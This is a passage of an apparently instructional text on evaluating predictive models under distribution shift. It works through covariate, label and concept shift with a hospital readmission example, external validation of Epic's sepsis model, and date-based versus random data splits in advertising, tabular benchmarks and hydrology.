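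Knowing what causes what can help analysts decide whether to expect covariate shift or label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, associate covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis predicts causes from effects, because diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic, pneumonia becomes more common but probably looks much the same on an X-ray. Readmission can't have caused the features, because the hospital recorded them first, so label shift is harder to justify there unless it comes from how people selected the records.

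### Accuracy can rise while precision collapses

Model A has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows its results per 10,000 patients in the pool, in the population behind the selective archive, and after the start of the home-visit service:

| | Pool | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Readmissions flagged | 350 | 70 | 70 |
| False alarms | 475 | 495 | 755 |
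| All patients flagged | 825 | 565 | 825 |
| Accuracy | 93.75% | 94.75% | 92.15% |
| Precision | 42.4% | 12.4% | 8.5% |

With label shift, accuracy rises by a point because the model is right about 95% of patients who are not readmitted and only 70% of those who are, and the first group is now a larger share of the population. But precision falls from 42% to 12%, so a nurse who calls every flagged patient now reaches someone who will be readmitted about one time in eight, down from two in five.

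The higher accuracy is also unimpressive. Predicting "no readmission" for everyone is right 95% of the time in the pool and 99% in the new population, so the gap between model A and this trivial rule widens from 1.25 to 4.25 percentage points.

Label shift doesn't change recall, the false-alarm rate or AUC, because none of them depends on how common readmissions are. Analysts who report only those measures would miss the drop in precision.

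### The same inputs with a different error

The home-visit service doesn't change the inputs, so the model flags the same 825 people. But the service prevents 280 of the 350 readmissions that the model had correctly flagged, which turns those flags into false alarms. It also prevents 120 of the 150 readmissions that the model had missed, which makes those predictions correct. The number of errors rises from 625 to 625 + 280 − 120 = 785, and the error rate from 6.25% to 7.85%.

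A check on the inputs can't reveal this, however many variables it covers. MMD would be zero, and a classifier trained to separate old patients from new ones would do no better than chance. Monitoring the model's predictions wouldn't help either, since they haven't changed. To detect the change, the analysts need to know which of the new patients were readmitted.

Even when the inputs change, their new distribution doesn't determine the model's error. Suppose analysts know only each patient's type of admission, and half of the admissions at a new hospital are emergencies. Under covariate shift, the readmission rates for emergencies (8%) and other admissions (3%) stay the same, so the overall rate is 5.5%. Under label shift, the share of emergencies stays at 64% among readmitted patients and 38.7% among the rest, so an overall share of 50% requires a readmission rate of 44.6%. A model that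 never predicts a readmission would therefore be wrong 5.5% of the time in the first case and 44.6% in the second, although the distribution of inputs is the same. Analysts can rule out 44.6% by common sense, but not from the unlabelled data alone.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the pool's joint distribution and the new population's input distribution exactly can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on that population only if a further assumption determines *P*(*y* given *x*) there. More unlabelled records give a better estimate of the input distribution, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, but they can't show which of the possible outcome patterns is the real one.

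Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating the error from the model's confidence. If a model is wrong on 6.25% of test records, the analysts find the confidence level below which 6.25% of the test records fall. If 9% of the new patients fall below the same level, the estimated error is 9%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues point out that the method must fail for some shifts. For example, the estimate would stay at 6.25% after the start of the home-visit service.

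### Importance weighting for covariate shift

If the analysts are willing to assume covariate shift, they can correct the score without any new outcomes. The expected loss for each kind of patient is then the same in both populations, so only the mix needs adjusting:

$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_x P_{\text{use}}(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \sum_x P_{\text{pool}}(x)\,\underbrace{\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{pool}}(x)}}_{w(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$$

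The right-hand side is an average over the pool with each loss weighted by *w*(*x*), so a kind of patient twice as common in the new population as in the pool counts double.

At the hospital with 70% emergencies, an emergency patient has a weight of 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 and a planned one has 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Suppose 68 of model A's 125 test errors were on the 800 emergency patients and 57 were on the 1,200 planned ones. If patients of each type are otherwise alike at the two hospitals, the weighted error rate is

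$$\frac{1.75 \times 68 + 0.5 \times 57}{2{,}000} \approx 7.4\%$$

With 40 features, the analysts can't count how common each kind of patient is, but they can train a classifier to tell pool patients from new ones. If they train it on equal numbers of each and it gives a patient an 80% chance of coming from the new hospital, that patient's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The same weights can be used to choose between models. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) applied them to cross-validation. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), this in theory gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error in the new population.

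Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient in the new population could also appear in the pool. Suppose 10% of the new hospital's patients are children and the pool has only adults. Weighting can't estimate the error for children because there are no children's records to weight. If the weighted error for adults is 5%, the overall error could be anywhere from 4.5%, if the model is right about every child, to 14.5%, if it is wrong about all of them.

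Even with overlap, a few heavily weighted records can dominate the result. The effective sample size measures how much precision the analysts lose this way:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of records. For the 2,000 test records above, it is about 1,455. The standard error of the weighted score is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.58 for 2,000 records drawn directly from the new hospital.

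The loss can be much greater when many features differ. Suppose ten unrelated yes/no features each go from 40% to 70%. Each feature reduces the effective sample size to 72.7% of its previous value, so the 2,000 records end up with an effective sample size of about 83. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) proved that in large samples adding a feature can never raise the effective sample size as a share of the records, and they recommended reducing the number of features before weighting. This improves precision, but it can undermine the method's assumption that patients with the same features have the same risk in both places. That assumption will fail if the analysts drop a feature that affects readmission and is more common at the new hospital.

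Another common remedy is to cap the largest weights, for example at 10. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that this steadies the estimate because the variance of the weighted loss depends on the average squared weight. However, a cap also introduces bias by giving too little weight to patients who are common in the new population but rare in the pool.

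### Re-estimating the readmission rate under label shift

If the analysts assume label shift instead, they can work out the new readmission rate from how many patients the model flags. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both populations, so with a new readmission rate of π the share of patients flagged is

$$\text{share flagged} = 0.70\,\pi + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)$$

and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05}$$

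If the model flags 5.65% of new patients, π is 0.0065/0.65, or 1%. The analysts can then calculate the new precision from π and correct the predicted risks. The odds of readmission are 5 to 95 in the pool and 1 to 99 in the new population, so they multiply each patient's predicted odds by (1/99)/(5/95), or 0.19. A predicted risk of 40% becomes about 11%.

Lipton and colleagues extended this calculation to any number of outcome classes. It works even with an inaccurate model, provided that the shift is a label shift, the pool contains every class that occurs in the new population, and the model's predictions differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. With two classes, the last condition means that recall and the false-alarm rate must differ. If they are close, the denominator is small and the estimate is unstable.

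The estimate can be rough even with a reasonable model. The false-alarm rate of 5% comes from 1,900 test records and has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which contributes a standard error of about 0.76 points to the estimate of π. With 10,000 new patients, the total standard error is about 0.84 points. The new readmission rate could plausibly be anything from zero to about 2.7%, and the precision anything from zero to about a third. The analysts could be confident that readmissions had become less common, but couldn't say much about how useful an alert would be.

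The formula's estimate can also be far from the true rate if its assumption is false. After the home-visit service starts, the model still flags 8.25% of patients, so the formula gives a readmission rate of 5%, but the real rate is 1%.

### Labelled records from the new population

For concept shift, the analysts need outcomes from the new population. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls it the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, because nothing in the original data shows how the relationship between the variables and the outcome has changed.

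A modest number of new outcomes is enough for a rough check of the error rate. With 500 followed-up admissions and an error rate near 8%, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. Recall is much harder to measure because, at a readmission rate of 1%, those 500 admissions would include only about five readmissions. The analysts would need around 10,000 admissions to get 100 readmissions. Precision takes less work because it depends only on flagged patients. Following up 100 of them would estimate a precision of 8.5% with a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is easily enough to show that precision is no longer 42%.

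### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Weighting and re-estimated rates each rely on one specific kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, instead proved a limit on the error in a new population that holds for any shift. It is for models that predict one of two classes and a loss of 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model *f* in a given class of models satisfies

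$$R_{\text{use}}(f) \leq R_{\text{pool}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

*R*<sub>pool</sub>(*f*) is the expected error that an ordinary test score estimates.

The divergence *d̂* measures how much the inputs differ between pool patients and new patients, but only in ways that matter to this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of pool patients and some fraction of new patients, and *d̂* is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of models. Calculating it requires no outcome data, and analysts can approximate it by training a classifier to tell pool patients from new ones.

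The square root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from *m* unlabelled records of each population. *v* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. For linear classifiers with 40 features, *v* is 41.

Finally, λ is the combined error of the best single model for both populations. If *f*\* is the model in the class with the smallest sum of errors, then

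$$\lambda = R_{\text{pool}}(f^*) + R_{\text{use}}(f^*)$$

The proof uses *f*\* as a stand-in for the right answers. On new patients, *f* can be wrong only if *f*\* is wrong or the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree on new patients exceeds the rate on pool patients by at most half the divergence. On pool patients they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most *R*<sub>pool</sub>(*f*) + *R*<sub>pool</sub>(*f*\*). Adding these limits to the error of *f*\* on new patients gives the bound, apart from the allowance for estimating the divergence.

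The analysts can't identify *f*\* or estimate λ without outcomes from the new population, since λ includes the error of *f*\* there. In the example from the section on checking the match, *y* equals *x* for 90% of the training records and 10% of the test records. The inputs match perfectly, so the divergence is zero, and the model's error on the training records is 10%. But any rule's error rates on the two sets add up to 100%, so λ is 1. The difference between the sets affects only λ, and comparing the inputs can't reveal it. Other bounds of this type also have a term that requires new outcomes, as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes.

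Ben-David and colleagues argue that λ is small in cases where people would want to reuse a model. Users of a spam filter receive different emails, for example, but mostly agree on what is spam. This assumption is reasonable for spam, but the home-visit service shows how it could fail at a hospital.

The bound is also too loose to give the hospital a useful number. With 40 features, 10,000 unlabelled records from each population and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 1.14, which is already above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take nearly nine million records from each population. The bound is more useful for showing what has to be true for a model to transfer: it must do well on the pool, the inputs must be similar in the relevant ways, and some single rule must work in both places.

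### The Epic sepsis model

The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, is a well-known case of a model that scored worse in new hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used the model to warn staff about it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays there and found an AUC of 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that, at the alert threshold the researchers used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a precision of 12%.

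The two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis as well as different patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A new definition of *y* changes *P*(*y* given *x*) even for the same patients, so the fall from around 0.8 to 0.63 doesn't measure the effect of a new population alone.

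Results from nine other hospitals in one network show how much the population can matter. In Patel and colleagues' table, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of stays), and 0.72 at the two with the least (4.0 and 4.8%). A higher sepsis rate alone wouldn't lower the AUC, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, and that the researchers suggested sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

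In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. On the same visits, the original model had lower AUCs at every site, between 0.65 and 0.84. All four systems had retrained the revised model locally, so the study doesn't show how well it would work at a hospital that hadn't retrained it.

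The results still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. At those settings, precision across the four systems ranged from 13 to 26%. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

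*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the definition from that of the population. It evaluates the same set of scores, from the revised model on 198,494 visits in one health system, against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

The mix of patients mattered even more. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was 0.92 for people who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those the hospital admitted. People who went home made up about two-thirds of the visits, and very few of them had sepsis. A high overall AUC therefore partly reflects how easy it is to tell these people from seriously ill patients. A hospital that wants to use the model only for admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

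Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions did not do so much worse elsewhere. Its reported AUC was 0.73, and Patel and colleagues' pooled figure from five later studies was 0.70. For general hospital patients, the AUC ranged from 0.69 at a Swiss hospital to 0.76 at one in North Carolina. The model was no better than chance (AUC 0.51) in one study of 467 patients receiving antibiotic treatment outside hospital.

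## Splitting data collected over time

Even a hospital that uses its model only on its own patients faces a change of population, because it builds the model on past patients and uses it on later ones. Treatments, staff and patients change in the meantime, causing a distribution shift called temporal drift. The hospital's records are dated, so analysts can look for drift before anyone uses the model, but a random split will hide it.

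### How a random split hides drift

Suppose the 10,000 admissions are spread evenly from January 2023 to December 2025. The readmission rate fell steadily from 6.5% to 3.5% because the wards got better at planning discharges. The average rate is 5%, which gives the usual 500 readmissions. The features don't reflect the improvement, so a model's average predicted risk will be the average rate in its training records.

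A random split puts about a fifth of each month's patients in the test set. The readmission rate is then about 5% in both sets, or exactly 5% if the analysts stratify. The model predicts an average risk of 5% for the test patients, which matches their readmission rate, so the predictions look right. But if the trend continues, the rate in the first half of 2026 will be 3.25%, and the model will predict about 154 readmissions for every 100 that happen.

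A random split makes the training and test sets match on every variable, including the date, so checking the match cannot reveal this problem. For a typical test patient, the training set contains about seven others who left hospital on the same day, but in real use it will contain nobody from that day or later. A flexible model may learn from patients discharged around the same time that, for example, those who left during a flu outbreak often came back, and so score well on test patients from the same week.

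If the analysts instead train on the first 8,000 admissions and test on the last 2,000, the readmission rate is 5.3% in the training set and 3.8% in the test set. The model predicts 106 readmissions in the test set, but only 76 happen. A chi-square test of the difference in readmission rates gives a p-value of 0.006. Splitting again to remove the difference would also remove the evidence of drift, though many analysts would take the p-value as a reason to do so.

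The problem is common outside medicine. In *SEROA*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied programs that identify the type of service behind encrypted network traffic and found that strong results on random splits did not carry over to later traffic.

### One cut-off date

The simplest alternative has four steps:

1. Sort the records by the date on which the model would make its prediction, which here is the day of discharge.
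2. Choose a cut-off date. To hold out 20% of the admissions, the hospital would choose about 26 May 2025.
3. Prepare the earlier records using only what the hospital knew by that date. This applies to the choice of variables, the averages that fill in missing values and the lists of categories.
4. Fit the model on the earlier records and test it on the later ones.

The test period then runs from late May to December, so it leaves out most of winter and spring. If readmissions depend on the season, holding out the whole of 2025 is better. This gives 3,333 test admissions but leaves fewer for training.

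Splitting data at a cut-off date can put samples from the same patient in both the training and test sets, so a test on new patients requires splitting by patient as well as by date. *Breath-Dx* (2026) does this for electronic noses, which detect disease from a patient's breath and whose sensors change as they age. Its training and test weeks never overlap, and all of a patient's samples are in the same set.

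### A gap for outcomes that take time to appear

On 26 May 2025, the hospital didn't yet know whether a patient discharged on 20 May would return within 30 days. The archive now records the outcome, but a model built on that date couldn't have used it. The analysts should therefore drop discharges from the 30 days before the cut-off, which removes about 270 admissions, 11 of them followed by a readmission.

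Keeping these patients and labelling them with what the hospital knew on 26 May would be worse. Someone discharged the day before would almost always count as "no readmission". If patients return at an even rate over the 30 days, about half of the 11 readmissions would have the wrong label.

The length of the gap depends on the outcome. To predict death within a year, the analysts would have to leave out a year of discharges, a third of their data. They may also want to allow for delays in deploying the model. If approval takes three months, the model's first patients will arrive about four months after its last training record, so a test with a four-month gap comes closer to those conditions.

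Some analysts, especially in finance, cross-validate on blocks of time and train on records from both before and after each test block. They must then leave a gap on each side, dropping earlier records whose outcomes overlap with the block and a further stretch of records after it, where its effects may linger. Using both sides keeps more of the data for training, but most of the models are still trained on records from after their test block, so the average score can hide drift too.

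### Rolling origins

A single cut-off date tests the model on one period, which may be unusual. With rolling origins, analysts repeat the procedure for several cut-off dates (the origins), each time testing on the period that follows. They can train on all the data up to each origin or only on a fixed length of recent data.

The table shows both versions applied to the three years of admissions, with a one-month gap before each origin. Overprediction is the average predicted risk minus the actual readmission rate.

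| Origin | Test period | Actual rate (%) | Overprediction, training on all earlier data (points) | Overprediction, training on 11 months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | January–June 2024 | 5.25 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mid-2024 | July–December 2024 | 4.75 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| End of 2024 | January–June 2025 | 4.25 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| Mid-2025 | July–December 2025 | 3.75 | 1.54 | 0.79 |

Training on all earlier data makes the overprediction grow, because the old records keep the average up while the actual rate falls. Training on only the latest 11 months keeps the overprediction constant, but leaves fewer than 200 readmissions to learn from. A model with many features might lose more from the smaller training set than it gains from the more recent data.

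These are expected values. With about 1,667 admissions in each test period, the standard error of each overprediction would be between 0.5 and 0.7 points, so the analysts couldn't conclude much from any single row and might not notice the rise in the fourth column. The average of that column, about 1.2 points, would be more convincing.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) shows how much the choice of split date can affect results. Across eight origins, the average F1 was 0.88, the spread was 0.06 and the lowest score was 0.77. A single cut-off that held out the last 25% of the data gave 0.80. The paper treats that figure as pessimistic, but scores mostly fell at later origins. If the decline continues, 0.80 may be a better guide to the next period than 0.88. A neural network that relies heavily on the order of events had the highest score on shuffled data,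 0.99, but also the largest drop, 0.12.

### The Avazu advertising records

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) compares random and date-based splits for predicting whether someone will click on an advert. The data are 40.4 million records of adverts shown over ten days in October 2014, published by the advertising company Avazu.

Liu trained logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days, then repeated this from a second origin one day later. For comparison, Liu trained and tested the models on a random split of all ten days. Liu ran every experiment with three training seeds.

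Besides AUC, Liu measured calibration error, which matters because advertisers use the predicted probability to decide how much to bid. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into 15 bands, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual click rate in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more records. These are the results for the first seed, with each date-based test on the day nearest to the training period:

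| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, first origin | AUC, second origin | Calibration error, random split (points) | Calibration error, first origin (points) | Calibration error, second origin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

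At the first origin, random splitting raised the AUC by about 0.014 for every model. At the second, it changed the AUC by less than 0.001 in either direction. The models ranked in the same order by AUC in all three tests, so the random split would have been enough if the only goal was to pick the model with the highest AUC.

Part of the 0.014 may come from the amount of training data, since the random split had 20% more training records than the first origin. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random split had only 1% more records than the second origin, and its advantage there was still between 0.009 and 0.019 on the third and fourth test days. Some days are also harder to predict than others, and a random test set averages over all ten.

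The calibration result is firmer, at least for logistic regression. On the day nearest the first origin, the calibration error measured on the random split was 55 to 62% of the error measured on the date-based test, depending on the seed. The error on the next day's traffic was therefore 1.6 to 1.8 times what an advertiser relying on the random split would have expected. For the neural networks, the percentage varied too much between seeds to support a conclusion; for DCN-v2, it ranged from 58 to 104%.

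Liu expected the calibration error to grow with the time since training, but it didn't. The table gives the error of logistic regression, averaged over the three seeds:

| Test day | Trained on 21–25 October (points) | Trained on 22–26 October (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 26 October | 0.91 | – |
| Monday 27 October | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Tuesday 28 October | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Wednesday 29 October | 0.57 | 0.73 |
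| Thursday 30 October | – | 1.07 |

The first model was best calibrated on the day farthest from its training data. On the Tuesday and the Wednesday, it was also better calibrated than the model trained on more recent data. Liu points out that ten days are too few to separate the effects of distance, date and day of the week, and that the two origins share most of their data. The results still show that drift isn't always steady, and that a test on one later day can make a model look better or worse than it usually is.

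Liu also tried to correct the models' predictions using the most recent records. A correction based on the six hours before each test period made calibration worse in about a third of cases (14 to 17 out of 48, depending on the seed). On all but the nearest test day, using 12 hours instead reduced the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5. Most of the benefit remained when Liu kept only 5% of the records from those 12 hours, so the number of records can't explain it. A hospital could have the same problem if it adjusted its model using only last week's discharges, since one week may differ from the next in ways that more records from that week can't correct.

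### Date-based splits and the ranking of methods

The Avazu models kept their ranking on the nearest days, but this doesn't always happen. For their TabReD benchmark, Rubachev and colleagues collected eight large datasets with dates, on tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. They made three date-based splits and three random splits with sets of the same sizes, then trained four methods on each split with 15 seeds.

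The kind of split changed the methods' relative performance and some of their rankings. Most clearly, the lead of XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, over neural networks shrank on six of the eight datasets when the test records were later than the training records. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may be better at exploiting leakage between records from the same period, but they didn't test this directly. Scores also varied more between random seeds on the later test sets.

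Researchers often can't repeat this check on older benchmarks. Of the 100 standard datasets that Rubachev and colleagues examined, 53 had no other serious problem and could contain drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a date-based split.

On the new benchmark, methods that look up similar training records did worse than expected from their results elsewhere. Rubachev and colleagues thought drift might make old records less useful for predicting new ones. Another group then found that the way the benchmark chose its validation records caused part of the shortfall.

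### Choosing validation records when the test set is later

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same eight datasets and always tested on the latest records. They changed only how they divided the earlier records between training and validation. The original benchmark trained on the oldest records and validated on the ones just before the test period. When Cai and Ye chose the validation records at random instead, performance on the later test set improved by 2.17% on average across 11 methods. (The percentages here are relative changes in AUC or in the typical size of the errors.)

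The hospital example shows why. The last 2,000 admissions are the test set, and the analysts need 1,600 of the first 8,000 for validation. Leaving aside the gap for outcomes, they have three options:

| Validation records | Period covered by the training records | Readmission rate in training (%) | Overprediction on the test set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest 1,600 | January 2023–November 2024 | 5.54 | 1.74 |
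| A random 1,600 | January 2023–May 2025 | 5.30 | 1.50 |
| The oldest 1,600 | June 2023–May 2025 | 5.06 | 1.26 |

Validating on the latest records leaves a gap of nearly six months between the training records and the test period. Choosing the validation records at random lets the training data run up to the test period. Validating on the oldest records does the same, and also removes the most outdated records from training.

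Cai and Ye measured this effect separately for three methods. They kept the validation and test sets the same and moved only the training records closer to the test period, which improved performance by 1.62% on average. In another comparison, they kept the training and test sets the same and chose validation records that were about as far in time from the training data as the test records were. This improved performance by 0.59%, presumably because the validation set then favoured models that coped with drift.

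The recommended split trains on the latest records before the test period and validates on older ones. It improved performance by 2.18%, almost exactly as much as random validation. Its scores were much steadier, with a standard deviation 17% higher than the original benchmark's, compared with 154% higher for random validation. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the figure for random validation combines results from three different splits.

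The methods that look up similar records improved more than most when their training data came from closer to the test period. Their poor results in the original benchmark were therefore partly due to the validation split.

These results support random validation sets but not random test sets. Cai and Ye had to measure every model on later records to show that random validation helped. In the hospital example, a random validation set changes the model and reduces its overprediction on later patients from 1.74 to 1.50 points. Using a random test set would not change the model, but would make its overprediction appear to be about zero. The score on the random validation records is also too favourable as an estimate of future performance, though it is useful for choosing between models.

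Analysts can avoid most of the problem by refitting the chosen model on all 8,000 earlier records, since the training data then reach the cut-off whichever records they used for validation. This is harder with neural networks, because analysts often use the validation set to decide when to stop training.

### Droughts in one set and floods in the other

Hydrologists commonly fit a model of river flow to the first 60 or 70% of a record and test it on the rest. Maier, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *On how data are partitioned in model development and evaluation*, accept that this imitates real use, but consider it a poor method. If the early years were mostly dry and the later ones wet, the model is tested largely on floods, which it never learned about. They compare this to teaching students only about groundwater and then setting an exam on rivers.

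Suppose a model's average error is 2 cubic metres per second in ordinary years and 10 in flood years, and two of the ten years on record had floods. Its average error over the ten years is 3.6. A test on the last two years will give an average error of 2, 6 or 10, depending on whether they include no flood year, one or both. If the floods came in random years, the chances of these results are 62%, 36% and 2%, respectively. The most likely result, 2, is much too low, and neither 6 nor 10 is close to 3.6. A test set containing a fifth of the ordinary days and a fifth of the flood days would give a result much closer to 3.6.

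Maier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. "Order-one" generalisation means doing well on new data from conditions the record already covers, and "order-two" means doing well in conditions nobody has recorded yet, such as a warmer climate. They want the training and test sets to both contain every kind of event, which tests order-one generalisation. They argue that a model has to pass this test before anyone should trust it in new conditions. This is reasonable, but a model that passes can still do badly in those conditions.

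A date cut isn't a reliable test of order-two generalisation either, because the later years may happen to resemble the earlier ones. Which split is better depends on why the years differ. If floods occur without a trend, the mix over ten years is a better guide to the next ten than the last two years are. But if they are becoming more common, a matched split will hide the change, as it hid the falling readmission rate.

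Zheng, Maier and colleagues (2018) ran the largest experiment on matching in hydrology, reported in *On lack of robustness in hydrological model development*. They built 902,483 neural networks for 754 catchments (areas that drain into a river) in Australia and the United States. They split ten years of daily data 80/20 with four methods and compared each method's average test error with a benchmark, the average error over many random splits. Depending on the method and catchment, the test error ranged from about 90% below the benchmark to about 50% above it.

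This was mostly because of where each method put the extreme days. One method put nearly all of them in the training set, so its test errors were far too low. DUPLEX put as many extreme days in the small test set as in the training set, and its test errors were usually too high. Another method grouped similar days and drew the same share of each group at random. Its test errors were right on average but varied widely from one split to the next, especially for rivers with rare, very high flows.

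These results show how easily a test can misrepresent the ten years on record, but not how well the models would predict later flows. None of the four methods split the data at a date, with earlier days for training and later days for testing, and the benchmark came from random splits. Zheng and colleagues also predicted each day's flow from rainfall and flow on up to ten previous days. Days from the same flood could end up in both the training and test sets, so the benchmark error may be lower than the error on a new flood.

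Simpler models are also sensitive to how the data are split. In *On the Robustness of Conceptual Rainfall‐Runoff Models*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2020) calibrated three such models 929,160 times on data from 163 Australian catchments. Performance generally varied a good deal between splits, and it varied more in dry catchments and those with very uneven flow.

Matching single days isn't possible for every model. Maier and colleagues explain that a model that tracks soil water needs consecutive days, because each day's state depends on the one before. Hydrologists can instead keep whole years together and put both wet and dry years in each set.

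### Fitting on older data and validating on newer data

The hydrologists' usual date cut has another drawback, similar to what Cai and Ye found. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split‐Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, imagined building a model in a past year, such as 1990, using only the data available then. They divided those data between calibration (fitting) and validation in 50 ways, then tested each resulting model on the years that followed. They did this for two models and 463 catchments in the United States, over a 35-year period.

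In every analysis, calibrating on older data and validating on newer data gave worse results in the later test years. Calibrating on all the available data and skipping validation was the most reliable choice. Calibrating on scattered years, such as every odd year, didn't solve the problem. According to *Can hydrologists improve model performance by calibrating their models to discontinuous data?* (2022), using the full record was rarely significantly worse than such schemes, and it was significantly better in about 25% of catchments on average and in more than half when the record was short.

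This finding is about how to use the data from before the test period. Shen and colleagues reached it by testing on later years, so it isn't evidence against doing that. Skipping validation would be riskier for more flexible models. Bierkens (2022), an editor of the journal that published the study, found it convincing but wrote that the conclusion needs testing with other types of model.

A later thesis by Shen, *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, recommends, as a compromise, validating the model first and then rebuilding it on all the data before using it. The hospital can do the same. In the first half of 2026, a model trained on admissions up to May 2025 would overpredict by 2.05 points. Refitting it on all 10,000 admissions would reduce this to 1.75 points.

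### Which question each split answers

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that random and date-based splits answer different questions, and that only a date-based split answers the one that matters in deployment. For the hospital, the questions are these:

| Split | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random or matched | How well would the model predict other admissions from 2023 to 2025? |
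| One cut-off date | How well would a model built in May 2025 have done over the rest of that year? |
| Rolling origins | How well do models built this way usually do in the following six months, and how much does that vary? |

The first question is sometimes the right one, as when analysts search for fraud among past bank transactions. Analysts predicting readmissions among next year's patients need to ask one of the other two. If all their data come from a single moment, no split can reveal drift.

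Analysts can also combine the two approaches to measure the effect of time itself. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well different neural networks withstand drift, divides the data into periods and makes a stratified 70/30 split within each one. It tests each model on the held-out 30% from the periods the model was trained on, and on all the data from later periods.

The hospital could treat each year as a period. Suppose a model trained on 2023 admissions has an error rate of 5.0% on held-out patients from that year and 6.5% on patients from 2025. The model may be out of date, or the 2025 patients may be harder to predict. To find out, the analysts can train a second model on 70% of the 2025 admissions and test both models on the other 30%. If the second model's error rate is 5.8% and the first's is still 6.5%, then 0.7 points of the increase come from the model's age and the other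 0.8 from the patients. With only 1,000 held-out admissions per year, differences this small could easily be due to chance, but a hospital network with a million admissions could measure them well.

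## Testing on a different population, and whether model rankings hold there

Training on one year's patients and testing on another's measures the effect of time. The same design works for places, scanners or kinds of patient. Analysts keep the matched test and add a second one on records chosen to differ from the training data. The second test gives some idea of how well the model would do elsewhere, and of whether the model that scored best on the matched test would still score best there.

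### Leaving out one source at a time

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 admissions come from five sites, with 2,000 admissions and 100 readmissions at each. To estimate how a model would do at a sixth site, the analysts can:

1. Set aside all the records from one site.
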